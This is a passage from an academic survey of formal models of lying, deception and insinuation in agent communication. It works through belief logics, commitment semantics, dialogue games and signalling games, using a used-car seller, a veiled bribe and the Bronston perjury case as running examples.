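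Ranking worlds by plausibility works even better, because b can then withdraw the conclusion. b might find it most plausible that a car hasn't been in an accident if it passed its inspection, but that it has been in one if it also has a new front wing. b then believes p when s mentions the inspection, and stops believing it when s goes on to mention the new wing. Sakama and colleagues' half-truth formula couldn't represent this change of mind.

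The insinuation is harder to model, because the modeller has to decide what "If you buy next door, have the mileage checked" says before updating b's beliefs. The modeller could treat it as m, "it is wise to check the mileage next door", and let b infer q, that the dealer turns back odometers. This gives b the right belief about the dealer, but it doesn't distinguish s from an honest adviser whose remark happens to make b suspicious. If the modeller instead treats the message as q, then s has openly accused the dealer, a credulous b takes q to be common belief between them, and s can't deny having meant q. Under the standard updates, everyone agrees on what a message says, even if they disagree about whether it's true or whether the speaker believes it. When s insinuates q, s relies on there being no such agreement.

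Some of the tools for relaxing this assumption already exist. Van Ditmarsch also presents his updates as action models, in which agents can be uncertain about which event has happened. He uses them for uncertainty about whether a speaker is truthful, bluffing or lying, and Ågotnes and colleagues use them for Mei's private lies. Neither paper applies them to insinuation, but a modeller could treat the seller's remark as one of two possible events, ordinary advice or an accusation. Agent b would find the accusation more plausible without ruling out the advice, while a manager listening in might find the advice more plausible. The seller could deny the accusation as long as the listener couldn't rule out that the remark was only advice.

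Halpern and Kets (2014) make a more basic change in *A Logic for Reasoning About Ambiguity* by letting agents interpret the same formula differently. They compare versions of the logic that differ in whether they assume the agents realise this. Modelling an insinuating seller would require a version in which s knows that the words are ambiguous, since s uses the ambiguity on purpose.

Either change would let a model represent two readings of the remark, but not everything that s gains from having both. Suppose b confronts s, who replies, "I only meant that you should check the mileage." If b is almost sure that s meant to accuse the dealer, b may not believe the reply, so it has little effect on b's beliefs about the dealer or about what s meant. Yet s worded the original remark so that this denial would be available.

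## The view that messages create public commitments and sincerity can be left out

Even if b doesn't believe that s was only giving advice about the mileage, b can't hold s answerable for an accusation. Models of belief don't represent this, because being answerable for a claim is different from believing it or being thought to believe it. A rival group of models starts from what speakers are answerable for and defines the meaning of a message as the commitment it publicly creates. Anyone who has the messages can then work out s's commitments to b without knowing what s believes.

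People already treat many acts this way. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999) points out that raising your hand at an auction counts as a bid even if you didn't mean to bid. Chopra, Christie and Singh's *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football referee, whose call makes something a foul in the game, whereas a fan who posts "foul by Smith" can only inform or misinform people.

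The practical motive for this view is that, as described earlier, a sincerity condition is hard to check from outside an agent. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2013) gives the same reason for making meanings public and uses the example of banks settling a trade. A protocol that lists only the order of the banks' messages omits the fact that settling means discharging the commitments the trade created.

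### The parts and life of a commitment

Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, treat a commitment as a data object with a debtor, who takes it on, and a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it. Its content is what the debtor is committed to, either that something is true or that the debtor will do something. The commitment may also have a condition that must hold before it takes effect. Com(s, b, p | c) means that s is committed to b that p, on condition c, and Com(s, b, p) is the same without a condition.

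Each commitment also has a state. Suppose b asks s to hand over the keys on Saturday if b pays by Friday:

| State | What it means | In the car sale |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | Someone has asked the debtor to take it on | s hasn't replied yet |
| Conditional | The debtor has accepted, and the condition is still open | s has agreed, but b hasn't paid |
| Active | The condition holds, and the content is still open | b has paid, and s still has the keys |
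| Fulfilled | The content has come true | s hands over the keys on Saturday |
| Violated | The content has turned out false | Saturday passes and s still has the keys |
| Cancelled | The debtor refused, the creditor let the debtor off, or the condition failed | b doesn't pay by Friday |

Requests create only precommitments because one agent normally can't commit another. But when s informs b that p, s creates Com(s, b, p), which is active at once.

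Fornara and Colombetti define promising in the same way, so "I will hold the car until Friday" creates the same commitment whether s sends it as information or as a promise. If s sells the car to someone else on Thursday, s violates this commitment, whatever s intended. FIPA's definitions did not include such commitments.

The drawback of this view is that it makes assertions look like promises. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, separates the two. In a dialectical commitment, an agent takes a position on a supposed fact, perhaps only for the sake of argument. In a practical commitment, an agent owes it to another to bring something about. A seller who has promised to hold a car can still decide to keep the promise, but can't change whether the car was in an accident.

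### Following the claim about the accident

Suppose s now tells b that the car has never been in an accident, which creates Com(s, b, p). Verdicchio and Colombetti, in *A Logical Model of Social Commitment for Agent Communication*, judge the content as of the moment the speaker made the commitment. If someone says at four o'clock that it will rain until midnight, the commitment is pending while the rain lasts and violated at 6:01 if the rain stops then. The car's history is already settled when s speaks, so on their definition, if the claim is false, s violates the commitment as soon as s makes it, even if nobody ever finds out.

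A working system needs some way to find out whether a claim is true. Fornara and Colombetti assign this job to a "notifier", which permanently marks the content as true or false. If a claim is about a whole period, the notifier marks it false if it fails at any moment, and otherwise marks it true when the period ends. This works for "the price will be 5 dollars for the next week". But the period covered by "has never been in an accident" is already over when s speaks. Taken literally, the rule would require the notifier to mark p as true immediately if it hasn't heard about the accident. The record would then show that s fulfilled the commitment, and b couldn't correct it after finding the repair bill. The rule seems to require a notifier that knows all the facts. For used cars, it would be safer to leave p unmarked until there is evidence either way.

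So b can check whether s has complied without access to s's mind, but b needs to know about the car as well as the messages. Some claims are easier to check than others. A mechanic can look for signs of a repaired chassis, but b would struggle to check that the last owner always drove gently.

Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026), in *G2CP*, avoid this difficulty by narrowing what a sender is committed to. In their protocol, agents built on large language models exchange operations on a shared database of linked facts instead of messages in English. An agent that sends an inform message is committed only to the claim that the facts it sends are in the database, which the receiver can check by running the same query. They report that, on 500 invented maintenance scenarios and 21 real cases, these agents used 73% fewer tokens (the units of text that such models process) than agents exchanging free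 text, and task accuracy improved by 34%. But if whoever entered the car's history left out the accident, s could pass the database check while misleading b.

Judging s by the facts also changes which sellers are at fault. The seller from the earlier example, who says p to fool b but whose repair bill belongs to another car, fulfils the commitment because p is true. FIPA would still count the message as a misuse of inform.

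Singh doesn't drop sincerity altogether. Borrowing from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he holds that a speaker who informs someone of p makes three claims at once, and he turns each into a commitment:

- Com(s, b, p): p is true.
- Com(s, b, Bel_s p): s believes p.
- A commitment to the group in which s and b trade, that s has reason to know p. In the formula, this means that whenever s says p in relevantly similar circumstances, p is true.

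The lying seller violates the commitment to believing p. Singh thinks other agents can't safely check that commitment in a system open to agents from many designers, so he builds protocols from the other two. The commitment to having reason to know p is useful against bluffing, because a seller who would say p about any car on the lot violates it even if this car is undamaged.

### How a liar answers a challenge

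To test whether s has reason to know p, b can ask for the reasons. Researchers in the dialogue-game tradition build this into the rules. They treat a conversation as a series of moves, with rules for when a player may make each move and how it changes the public record. Each player has a commitment store, which lists what that player has said and is prepared to defend. If b challenges p, s must give an argument for it, and b can refuse to accept p until satisfied.

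Sklar and colleagues wanted agents to be able to lie and still answer challenges. Write K_s for the seller's beliefs together with everything in b's commitment store. A set of statements supports p if it yields an argument for p that the agent has no reason to doubt. The two conditions for sending assert(p) are then:

- Honest: K_s supports p.
- Lying: K_s supports ¬p, but K_s together with J_s supports p.

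J_s is a private set of invented justifications, which s doesn't believe but uses as if it did. Suppose K_s includes the repair bill, and J_s contains "that bill was for another car" and "the previous owner swore that nobody had ever hit this one". With these added, the bill no longer counts against p, and s has an argument for p. J_s may also contain just p, in which case s claims p without giving a reason. Whichever condition s uses, the public effect is that p goes into the seller's commitment store and b's store doesn't change.

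Neither condition covers bluffing. If s never looked into the car's history, K_s supports neither p nor ¬p, so s may neither assert p honestly nor lie about it. This looks like an oversight, since a seller who knows nothing about the car could invent a justification just as easily as one who has seen the bill.

A challenge can force s into further lies. When b asks about the repair bill, s replies that it was for another car. This reply is also an assertion, so it goes into the seller's store, and b can ask which car. The seller must then invent another answer, and b may still not accept p. Each lie may also prevent s from later saying something true that might help justify the price, such as that the front wing is new.

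The seller also has to remember who heard what. Sklar and colleagues give each agent a separate set of inventions for each listener, so s can deny the accident to b while admitting it to an insurer. If b and the insurer compare what they were told, they will discover the contradiction. The seller can prevent this by telling everyone the same lie, but would then be unable to claim insurance for the accident.

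These difficulties don't always favour honest agents. Sklar and colleagues argue that inventing justifications for a lie is generally no harder computationally than finding an acceptable argument for a truth, and may be easier in the short run. An honest seller with disorganised papers could have more trouble answering b than a liar with a plausible story.

A lie ends when the speaker retracts it, and the speaker can then delete it from the private set. In their classroom example, the teacher retracts the wrong answer by saying "so what I said to begin with was wrong", or just "yes, you're right". But their six types of move don't include retracting, and their rules for assert only add to the speaker's store, so the formal model doesn't cover how p leaves the public record.

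### Taking back an honest mistake

Honest speakers also need to retract claims. Suppose s believed p when selling the car and found the repair bill a week later. Under Fornara and Colombetti's rules, only the creditor can cancel a commitment, so s can't withdraw p without b's agreement. s can inform b that ¬p, but this creates a second commitment, and s can't fulfil both. The rule protects b from sellers who say whatever they like and withdraw it when caught, but it also gives an honest seller little reason to admit a mistake.

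A group of traders could soften the rule with what Singh calls a metacommitment, which governs what agents may do with their commitments. For example, a seller who corrects a claim within a month might owe the buyer a free repair instead of a full refund.

*Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate question of whether a speaker ought to retract. It extends the belief-based framework in which Pablo lied about the cemetery, and uses FIPA's disconfirm as the act of retracting. In the paper's example, a legal assistant relying on an old rule tells a client that she has 30 days to appeal. The assistant later learns that the limit is 15 days.

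They judge the honesty of each message by what the speaker believed when sending it, so the assistant's mistake never becomes a lie. They then prove that a ban on dishonest messages never requires the assistant to correct an honest mistake, because keeping quiet isn't a dishonest message. To require a correction, they add a duty of persistent honesty. An agent breaks this duty if it no longer believes something it said, thinks the hearer would still find it credible, and doesn't retract it.

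A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, agrees that the assistant must speak up while the client can still appeal in time. If the assistant learns the rule after the 15 days are over, speaking up prevents no harm. The consequentialist then permits silence, but the duty of persistent honesty still requires a retraction.

This duty depends on what the assistant now believes, which Icard and colleagues take as given, so the client couldn't enforce it from the messages alone. A commitment system could tie the duty to a public event instead. For example, s might have to correct p within a day of receiving a copy of the repair bill from anyone. This rule would cover a seller who is emailed the bill and ignores it, but not one who finds it in a drawer and throws it away.

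### What an insinuation commits the seller to

"If you buy next door, have the mileage checked" contains no assertion. Fornara and Colombetti could represent it as a conditional request, which creates a precommitment with b as the debtor and s as the creditor. If b answers "I will", b becomes committed to s to have the mileage checked. s has no commitment to b, and q, the claim that the dealer turns back odometers, doesn't appear in the record.

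Singh notes that people can make a request by hinting. He adds that in an agent language the message type is explicit, so nobody has to work out which act the sender is performing. He leaves considerations such as Grice's maxims to pragmatics.

A modeller who thinks that s should answer for q can extend commitments to what speakers imply. Singh proposes something similar at the end of his paper, where he suggests treating the implicit claims behind a message as presuppositions that everyone in the conversation becomes committed to if nobody challenges them. Counting q as such a claim has odd results. If b says nothing, both s and b become committed to q. If b asks "Are you saying that he turns back odometers?", s can say no and never become committed. An honest adviser who had nothing against the dealer but used the same words would be committed to q whenever the buyer kept quiet.

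A better rule would commit only the speaker, and only to what a reasonable hearer would take the words to convey. This standard is still public because it doesn't depend on what the speaker intended. But observers can disagree about what a reasonable hearer would infer, and then they can't determine the commitments from the messages alone. Asher and Lascarides address this problem by modeling conversation as a game.

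The other option is to accept that s is not committed to q. The model then explains what s gains by insinuating, since b comes to suspect the dealer without s taking on a commitment. This seems closer to how insinuation works, because a speaker whom others can hold to q has lost the main reason for not saying q outright. The buyer can still ask s directly whether q is true, and if s says yes, s becomes committed to q. The dealer next door is worse off, since he isn't part of the conversation and can't ask.

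The misleading truth about the inspection may leave more evidence in the record. If b asks whether the car has been in an accident, Fornara and Colombetti treat the question as a request for s to inform b either way. "It passed its inspection last month" creates a commitment that s fulfils, since the car did pass, but the record shows that b's question is still unanswered. They also suggest that agents who join a conversation could be committed to accepting, carrying out or rejecting each request within a time limit. A seller who did none of these in time would violate a commitment without having said anything false. If b never asked about accidents, the record would show nothing wrong.

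### Liars and honest mistakes

The main objection to leaving sincerity out is that the record is the same for liars and honest speakers. Suppose two sellers each tell b that a crashed car has never been in an accident. One has hidden the repair bill, and the other went through all the papers and found nothing. Both send the same message, take on the same commitment to p, and violate it. The first seller also has a set of invented justifications, which b can't see.

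Defenders of commitments can reply that b doesn't need to tell the two sellers apart to get a refund. Either way, b paid for an undamaged car and didn't get one. The contract of sale could include a conditional commitment, Com(s, b, "s refunds b" | ¬p), which depends on the accident, not on what s believed. This also gives an honest seller a reason to check the car carefully. Fornara and Colombetti (2003), in *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language*, and Verdicchio and Colombetti leave sanctions out of the meaning of messages so that each community of agents can choose its own.

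Sellers can respond to such a sanction by claiming less. Saying "As far as I know, it has never been in an accident" commits s only to believing p, so b again needs evidence of what s believes.

The reply is also weaker when b has to decide whether to deal with s again. Over many sales, a seller who denies every accident will probably violate more commitments than one who makes occasional mistakes. But a liar who denies only the accidents that buyers are unlikely to discover could have a better record than an honest seller who is sometimes wrong. After a single violation, b can't tell from the record whether s needs to check cars more carefully or is likely to lie again. If b found out that s already had the repair bill on the day of the sale, b would know that s had lied and not just failed to check.

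## The view that lies and hints are moves in a game

b can't tell from a record of broken commitments whether s was careless or dishonest, but b can also ask what s stood to gain. Economists and some linguists build their models around that question by treating a conversation as a game, in which s chooses what to say, b chooses how to respond, and each outcome has a payoff for both. These models need no separate rules for lying and hinting. Speakers lie or hint when doing so improves their payoff, and hearers who know this can allow for it.

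The usual solution to these models is an equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same, and b's beliefs after each message are the ones b ought to have, given how sellers behave.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they affect the payoffs only through what the hearer does next. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. In it, a sender who knows some fact sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both.

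Suppose first that s wants the highest possible price, whatever the car is like. If b paid more whenever a seller said "It has never been in an accident", every seller would say it, and those with crashed cars would be lying. The claim would then carry no information, so b would do best to ignore it. This outcome is a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides' interests partly coincide. Suppose b has bought the car and asks s, who also runs a workshop, how much to spend on repairs. To use invented numbers, the car needs between 0 and 1,000 of work, with every amount equally likely, and s knows the amount. The buyer wants to spend exactly what the car needs, and the seller wants b to spend 100 more than that. For each of them, spending too much is as bad as spending too little by the same amount.

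An exact figure won't work, because if b spent whatever s named, s would name 100 too much. If b subtracted 100 to allow for this, s would add 200, and so on. But s can say "a small job" when the car needs less than 300 and "a big job" when it needs more. Then b spends the middle of the range, 150 or 650. When the car needs exactly 300, s would like b to spend 400, which is 250 away from both, so s doesn't mind which answer b hears. Below 300 s prefers the first answer, and above 300 the second, so s has no reason to misreport. These two answers reduce b's average error to 145, from the 250 it would be if b had no advice and spent 500.

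If s wanted only 50 extra, three answers would work, so advice can be more precise when interests are closer. In the standard version of the model, both sides would do better on average if the receiver knew the truth, so the workshop owner's freedom to misreport hurts the owner as well as b.

The words don't matter here. The owner could say "exactly 700" for a small job and "exactly 1,000" for a big one, and a buyer who knew the custom would still spend 150 or 650. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, proves that whenever cheap talk conveys anything in equilibrium, the sender could convey the same thing while lying. In the 1982 model, the sender could also convey it by telling the truth, though not the whole truth.

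Sobel also describes a result he obtained with Navin Kartik for games in which messages have a natural order from low to high. Once Sobel and Kartik eliminate strategies that no sensible player would choose, only the highest messages remain in use. Everybody exaggerates without fooling anyone. A lie that b fully anticipates can't deceive b, because b responds to how sellers use the words rather than to what the words mean.

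### Lying by meaning, deceiving by effect

We can tell which of these messages are lies only if the model gives them accepted meanings that stay the same however people use the words. Sobel defines a lie without mentioning the hearer. The accepted meaning of a message is that the truth is among certain possibilities, and the message is a lie if the sender believes the truth is not among them.

Deception, by contrast, depends on what the hearer comes to believe. A message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message n, such that

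belief after m = k × (belief after n) + (1 − k) × error,

where k is less than 1, "error" is some belief that gives the truth no chance at all, and the belief after n gives it at least some. In other words, m leaves b with the belief that n would have produced, diluted with falsehood. If there are only two possibilities, such as crash or no crash, m is deceptive whenever some other message would have led b to give the truth a higher probability.

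Sellers can lie without deceiving. Suppose all the dealers in town call a fair car "good" and a good car "excellent", and b knows this. Calling a fair car "good" is then a lie, but b correctly concludes that the car is fair. Bald-faced lies also count as lies without deception, because they are false by their accepted meaning and don't change what b believes. Sobel acknowledges that most ironic remarks are also lies under his definition, so it doesn't distinguish a bald-faced liar from a seller who ironically says "The bodywork is perfect" about a car with an obvious dent.

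The remark about the inspection is true, so s deceives b without lying. Suppose the remark leads b to think that an accident is only 10% likely, whereas an admission would have made b certain of one. By making the remark instead of admitting the accident, s leaves b further from the truth.

Economists also study games in which lying is impossible. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", where agents can withhold information but can't lie. FIPA's sincerity condition would put s in this position if every agent obeyed it. Silence might not help s much. If b knows that s knows the car's history, b can treat silence as an admission of damage, since the seller of an undamaged car would say so. But if b thinks s may not know the history, ignorance could also explain the silence. Sobel notes that partial disclosure may then be the only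 equilibrium, and counts it as deceptive.

A hearer b can reason perfectly and still be deceived. Suppose half of all cars have been in an accident, half the sellers of those cars admit it, and all the other sellers say "never". On hearing "never", b should assign an accident a probability of one third, which is statistically correct. Yet a seller who says "never" about a crashed car has deceived b, because admitting the accident would have raised that probability to 1.

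Sobel's definition compares a message with the other messages s could have sent, so it can class a sincere insinuation with a misleading one. Suppose the dealer next door really does turn back odometers. The buyer at first thinks this 20% likely, the advice to check the mileage raises it to 60%, and an open accusation would have raised it to 90%. The advice moves b towards the truth, but Sobel's definition counts it as deceptive because s could have moved b further. Sobel considers comparing b's beliefs with what b believed beforehand instead, but rejects this for good reasons. It could make a message deceptive even if b ignored it, and it could leave some senders with no honest option.

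Sobel borrows Austin's terms, calling lying locutionary and deception illocutionary. He reserves "perlocutionary" for consequences such as damage, which occurs when another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. But changing somebody's beliefs is already a perlocutionary act in Austin's sense, so deception as Sobel defines it isn't a speech act in the sense used here.

### Penalties for lying and for deceiving

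If lying and deceiving can occur separately, a market can punish either one. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) give each its own penalty and find that the two penalties affect communication in opposite ways.

Their model applies to any sender who knows more than the receiver and has to use an imperfect language. At the car dealer's, suppose that s knows what the car is worth, v, and that an honest description must follow a grading scheme based on age and mileage. The grade is v + x, where x is an error in the scheme, since some cars are better or worse than their papers suggest. The seller reports a grade r, and b then estimates the car's value at P(r). The seller's payoff is

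P(r) − (c/2)(r − v − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − v)².

The seller gains from a high estimate, pays a lying cost for departing from the prescribed grade, and pays a deception cost if b's estimate is wrong. The numbers c and e set the size of the two costs. (In the full model, s has only a noisy estimate of v.)

With only a lying cost, the seller s reports the prescribed grade plus a fixed exaggeration. The buyer b can subtract the exaggeration but can't correct the error in the grade. A higher lying cost reduces the exaggeration, but b learns nothing more about the car.

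A deception cost gives s a reason to correct the grade. If the car is better than its mileage suggests, s reports a higher grade so that b won't underestimate it. This makes the report more informative, so b relies on it more. Each extra point of exaggeration then raises b's estimate by more, which tempts s to exaggerate further. Because b expects this and subtracts the average exaggeration, b isn't deceived by it. Raising the lying cost has the opposite effect, because s has to stay closer to the grade, including its errors.

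The figures below come from putting invented penalties into Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas. They apply when s knows v exactly and when car values and grading errors have the same standard deviation, which is set to 1 and used as the unit for measuring exaggeration.

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average exaggeration | Grading error left in the report | b's uncertainty left after the report |
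|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 72% | 28% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 97% | 48% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 11% | 1% |

Raising the lying cost tenfold almost eliminates the exaggeration, but b learns less about the car. If the deception cost is raised tenfold instead, b learns nearly everything, with more exaggeration. Cutting the lying cost to a tenth lets b learn just as much, but the exaggeration becomes enormous.

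As the lying cost approaches zero, b learns everything s knows, while the exaggeration and the seller's total costs grow without limit. At exactly zero, nothing ties reports to grades, and the only equilibrium of the type studied is babbling. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking the limit literally and add that a sender in this position would probably refuse to communicate if allowed to.

They also look for the lowest expected penalty for the sender that makes reports almost fully informative. When lying and deception carry separate penalties, this requires a very high penalty for deception and a moderate one for lying, which tolerates some untruth. If the penalty falls mainly on reports that are both untrue and deceptive, the sender's expected penalty can come close to zero.

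A true report can mislead in such a market. If b expects an exaggeration of 0.62, a seller s who reports the exact value leads b to think the car is worth less than it is. With only a lying cost, s risks little as long as the grade is accurate, but a deception cost gives s a reason to exaggerate as much as everyone else.

The results depend on bell-shaped distributions, costs that rise with the square of the deviation, and strategies that are linear in what s knows. There is also the practical problem that an official who fines deception has to know what b came to believe and what s knew, a requirement that advocates of public commitments had hoped to avoid. But Bertomeu and Cheynel's deception cost can instead come from shared ownership or the wish to stay on good terms with the receiver. A seller who gives a two-year warranty would also bear some of it without anyone investigating beliefs.

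### The veiled bribe

Game theorists explain hints by the speaker's uncertainty about what kind of person is listening. The main example in *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) is a driver who wants to bribe a police officer to get out of a ticket. A corrupt officer will take the money, but an honest one may arrest the driver for offering it. The driver doesn't know which kind this officer is, and can offer the bribe openly, say nothing and pay the ticket, or drop a hint such as "Can we sort this out here?"

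The following numbers are invented. The bribe is 50, the ticket costs 100, and an arrest costs the driver the equivalent of 1,000. Half the officers are corrupt. Of these, 80% understand the hint and accept the bribe, while the rest write a ticket. Honest officers also write a ticket when they hear the hint, but never arrest the driver for it.

- Open offer: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 525
- Silence: 100
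- Hint: 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 80

The 0.4 is the chance that the officer is corrupt and understands the hint. Hinting is the cheapest option because it gets most of the benefit of a bribe with corrupt officers, without risking arrest by honest ones.

This result depends heavily on how often honest officers arrest drivers for hinting. If they arrest one hinting driver in ten, the expected cost of a hint rises from 80 to 125, and the driver should keep quiet. With these numbers, hinting is better than silence only if honest officers arrest fewer than about 4.4% of hinting drivers, because an arrest costs so much more than a ticket.

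If nearly all officers are corrupt, the open offer can be best:

| Situation | Open offer | Silence | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half corrupt, hints never punished | 525 | 100 | 80 |
| Half corrupt, honest officers punish 10% of hints | 525 | 100 | 125 |
| 99% corrupt, hints never punished | 59.50 | 100 | 60.40 |

In the last row, the driver risks little by making an open offer and loses more by hinting, because some corrupt officers miss the hint. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) also mention that indirect speech may obscure the message. If every corrupt officer understood the hint and no honest officer punished it, an open offer would never be better for the driver than a hint.

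Honest officers may fully understand the hint. Pinker and colleagues explain that these officers don't act on it because they couldn't prove a bribery attempt beyond a reasonable doubt. The model therefore requires a gap between what an officer suspects and what an officer can prove.

*Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) extends the theory to everyday requests, where the penalties are emotional rather than legal. The seller's insinuation works similarly. Some buyers will be grateful for a warning about the dealer next door, but others may be his friends and would repeat an open accusation to him. Advice to have the mileage checked warns the grateful buyers and gives the friends little to repeat.

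The calculation treats the officers' behaviour as fixed, but it could change. If only drivers offering bribes asked "Can we sort this out here?", courts would learn to treat the question as an offer and honest officers could make arrests. The hint keeps working only if enough innocent drivers ask the same question. A full model of hinting would have to include these drivers and explain why the question has an innocent reading.

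### A misleading answer in court

Bribes and insinuations both rely on words with more than one reading, so a hearer has to decide which readings to hold the speaker to. The rule for this in the previous section is based on what a reasonable hearer would infer. In *Strategic conversation*, Asher and Lascarides (2013) use a game to specify when a hearer can rely on such an inference.

The main example is a real cross-examination. A prosecutor asked a witness named Bronston whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston said no. The prosecutor then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account. A court convicted him of perjury, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that the prosecutor should have asked a follow-up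 question.

Grice's theory has trouble explaining why anybody took Bronston's reply as a "no". As Asher and Lascarides reconstruct the theory, the hearer has to assume that the speaker shares the questioner's goal of getting a true and informative answer. The prosecutor did not assume this, since he thought Bronston was hiding a bank account. The theory therefore implies that the reply should have meant no more to him than "I'm six feet tall", but he, like most people, heard it as an answer.

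Asher and Lascarides conclude that people can follow the rules of coherent dialogue without sharing goals. By default, hearers take a remark that follows a question as an indirect answer if it could be one. Asher and Lascarides call it rhetorical cooperativity when a speaker makes the kind of move that a helpful speaker would make, whether or not the speaker is trying to help. They contrast this with a senator's spokesman who, when asked whether somebody else had bought the senator's suits, kept repeating that the senator had reported every gift. The spokesman used words with their ordinary meanings but didn't even appear to answer.

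An implication is "safe" if the hearer can reliably treat it as part of the public record. It can be reasonable to draw an implication that isn't safe. Safety is also separate from credibility. If s says flatly that the car has never been in an accident, b can safely hold s to that claim, whether or not b should believe it.

To test for safety, Asher and Lascarides start with a small game. The prosecutor considers two kinds of witness, an evasive one who wants to mislead him and a straightforward one who doesn't. He has heard the remark about the company and can treat it as a "no" on the record or as no answer. Treating it as a "no" is worth 2 to him if the witness is straightforward and −2 if the witness is evasive, and treating it as no answer is worth 0. If w is the probability that the witness is evasive, the expected value of recording a "no" is

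2(1 − w) − 2w = 2 − 4w,

which is positive if w is less than one half. They argue that w should start out low, because witnesses generally want to look cooperative to the judge and jury. With an invented value of 25%, recording a "no" is worth 1, so the prosecutor should do it.

This game leaves out the option of a plain "No", which Bronston could have said. An evasive witness would almost never say it, because it leaves no doubt about what he is claiming. A straightforward witness who wants a "no" on the record has every reason to say it. So Bronston's failure to say it is evidence that he is evasive.

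Suppose that straightforward witnesses would say "No" four times out of five (another invented figure) and that evasive witnesses never would. Out of 100 witnesses, 25 are evasive and 75 are straightforward. Sixty of the straightforward witnesses say "No", so 40 witnesses say something else. Of those 40, 25 are evasive, so w rises to 62.5%. Recording a "no" is now worth −0.5, and the prosecutor should treat the remark as no answer and ask again.

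In general, an interpretation is safe if it is still the hearer's best choice after we add to the game a message that states the interpretation outright. The added message can't change the original payoffs, and the hearer may revise the probabilities only to reflect that the speaker didn't send it.

Some indirect answers pass this test. Suppose a customer asks an opera box office for two seats in the dress circle, and the clerk offers two seats in the stalls. The customer can safely conclude that the dress circle has none. Both want the customer to find seats, and the clerk's reply helps more than a plain "no" would, so the customer has no reason to be suspicious of the missing "no".

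A small change in wording can also make an implication safe. If Bronston had said "Only my company had an account", he could not plausibly have denied answering for himself. The word "only" excludes alternatives, and the question had just made Bronston the obvious alternative. Asher and Lascarides think this answer would have sustained the perjury conviction, even though it doesn't state outright that he had no account.

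The test is useful to b at the car dealer's. If b asks about accidents and s mentions the inspection, b should wonder why s didn't simply say "no", and should repeat the question. The advice about the mileage also fails the test, because a seller who was willing to be held responsible for an accusation could have made one directly.

But this result depends on how often b thinks a straightforward speaker would give a plain answer. If straightforward witnesses said "No" only two times out of five, because many people like to explain themselves, w would rise only to about 36%. Recording a "no" would still be worth about 0.57, and Bronston's implication would count as safe. Asher and Lascarides assume that leaving out the plain answer raises w above one half. This seems right for a yes-or-no question in court, but less obviously right for casual conversation, where people often leave out the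 "no".

### Winning over a jury

Bronston also had an audience that took no part in the exchange. *Credibility and its Attacks* (Venant, Asher and Dégremont, 2014) models conversations in which two opponents try to look good to a jury, which may be a real jury, voters or an imagined neutral observer. It defines credibility by speakers' commitments, whereas game theorists usually define a credible message by its effect on what the receiver believes. Speakers lose credibility when somebody shows that they committed themselves to something absurd or refutable that would have served their interests if unchallenged.

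On this view, commitment comes in three strengths. A speaker may be committed to something on every possible reading of a remark, on the readings a hearer would normally prefer, or only on some readings. An opponent can attack even the weakest kind. In the 1988 US vice-presidential debate, Dan Quayle said he had as much experience in Congress as Jack Kennedy had when he sought the presidency. His opponent, Lloyd Bentsen, replied that he had known Kennedy and told Quayle, "you're no Jack Kennedy". Quayle had compared only their experience, but Bentsen attacked the suggestion that they were of the same calibre.

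Quayle could have answered that he hadn't meant the flattering comparison. Venant and colleagues point out that this reply would have made his original remark useless, since he would have had to give up the comparison. Similarly, a seller who says "I only meant that you should check the mileage" avoids having to defend the accusation, but also withdraws it in front of anyone who was listening.

In one scoring rule, the jury multiplies the value of a speaker's good points by the probability that the speaker is honest. If a speaker has earned 10 points and a successful attack leaves the jury 60% sure of the speaker's honesty, the score drops to 6. A series of small attacks can therefore make a debate unwinnable for the speaker.

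The rule has a technical flaw. The jury starts with a probability of zero that either speaker is dishonest, and updating by Bayes's rule can never raise a probability from zero. For the rule to work, the jury has to start with at least a slight suspicion, and the strength of that suspicion will affect how much damage an attack does.

Venant and colleagues chose this approach partly because they think the usual signalling games don't suit debates. In those games, when two speakers' interests conflict completely, anything one gains by speaking is a loss to the other, so the other should ignore what was said. In a real debate, ignoring an opponent would be foolish. Adding a jury solves this, since each speaker has to worry about how the jury will judge an unanswered claim.

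They also argue that deception is impossible in signalling games because every player knows what the others want. This seems too strong. If only half the sellers of crashed cars admit the accident, as in the earlier example, b can know what sellers want and still be deceived about a particular car. The witness's preferences are also uncertain in the prosecutor's game, which is why it has two kinds of witness.

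### Messages listed in advance

The main objection to all these models is that the modeller has to list the possible messages and their accepted meanings before the game begins. Real speakers can say indefinitely many things, and a good hint often uses words in a way that nobody anticipated. The prosecutor's first game included the remark about the company and a refusal to answer but left out a plain "No", which led him to the wrong conclusion. A critic can ask how he could have known that this message was missing.

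Asher and Lascarides reply that the list doesn't have to be complete. To test an interpretation, the hearer needs only one extra message, which states that interpretation outright. Other possible remarks don't affect the test, so it always ends after a limited number of steps. Asher and Lascarides also fix only the literal meanings in advance, and the hearer works out the speaker's further commitments within the game. Similarly, Sobel's accepted meanings determine which messages are lies, but they don't require anyone to use or understand the messages literally.

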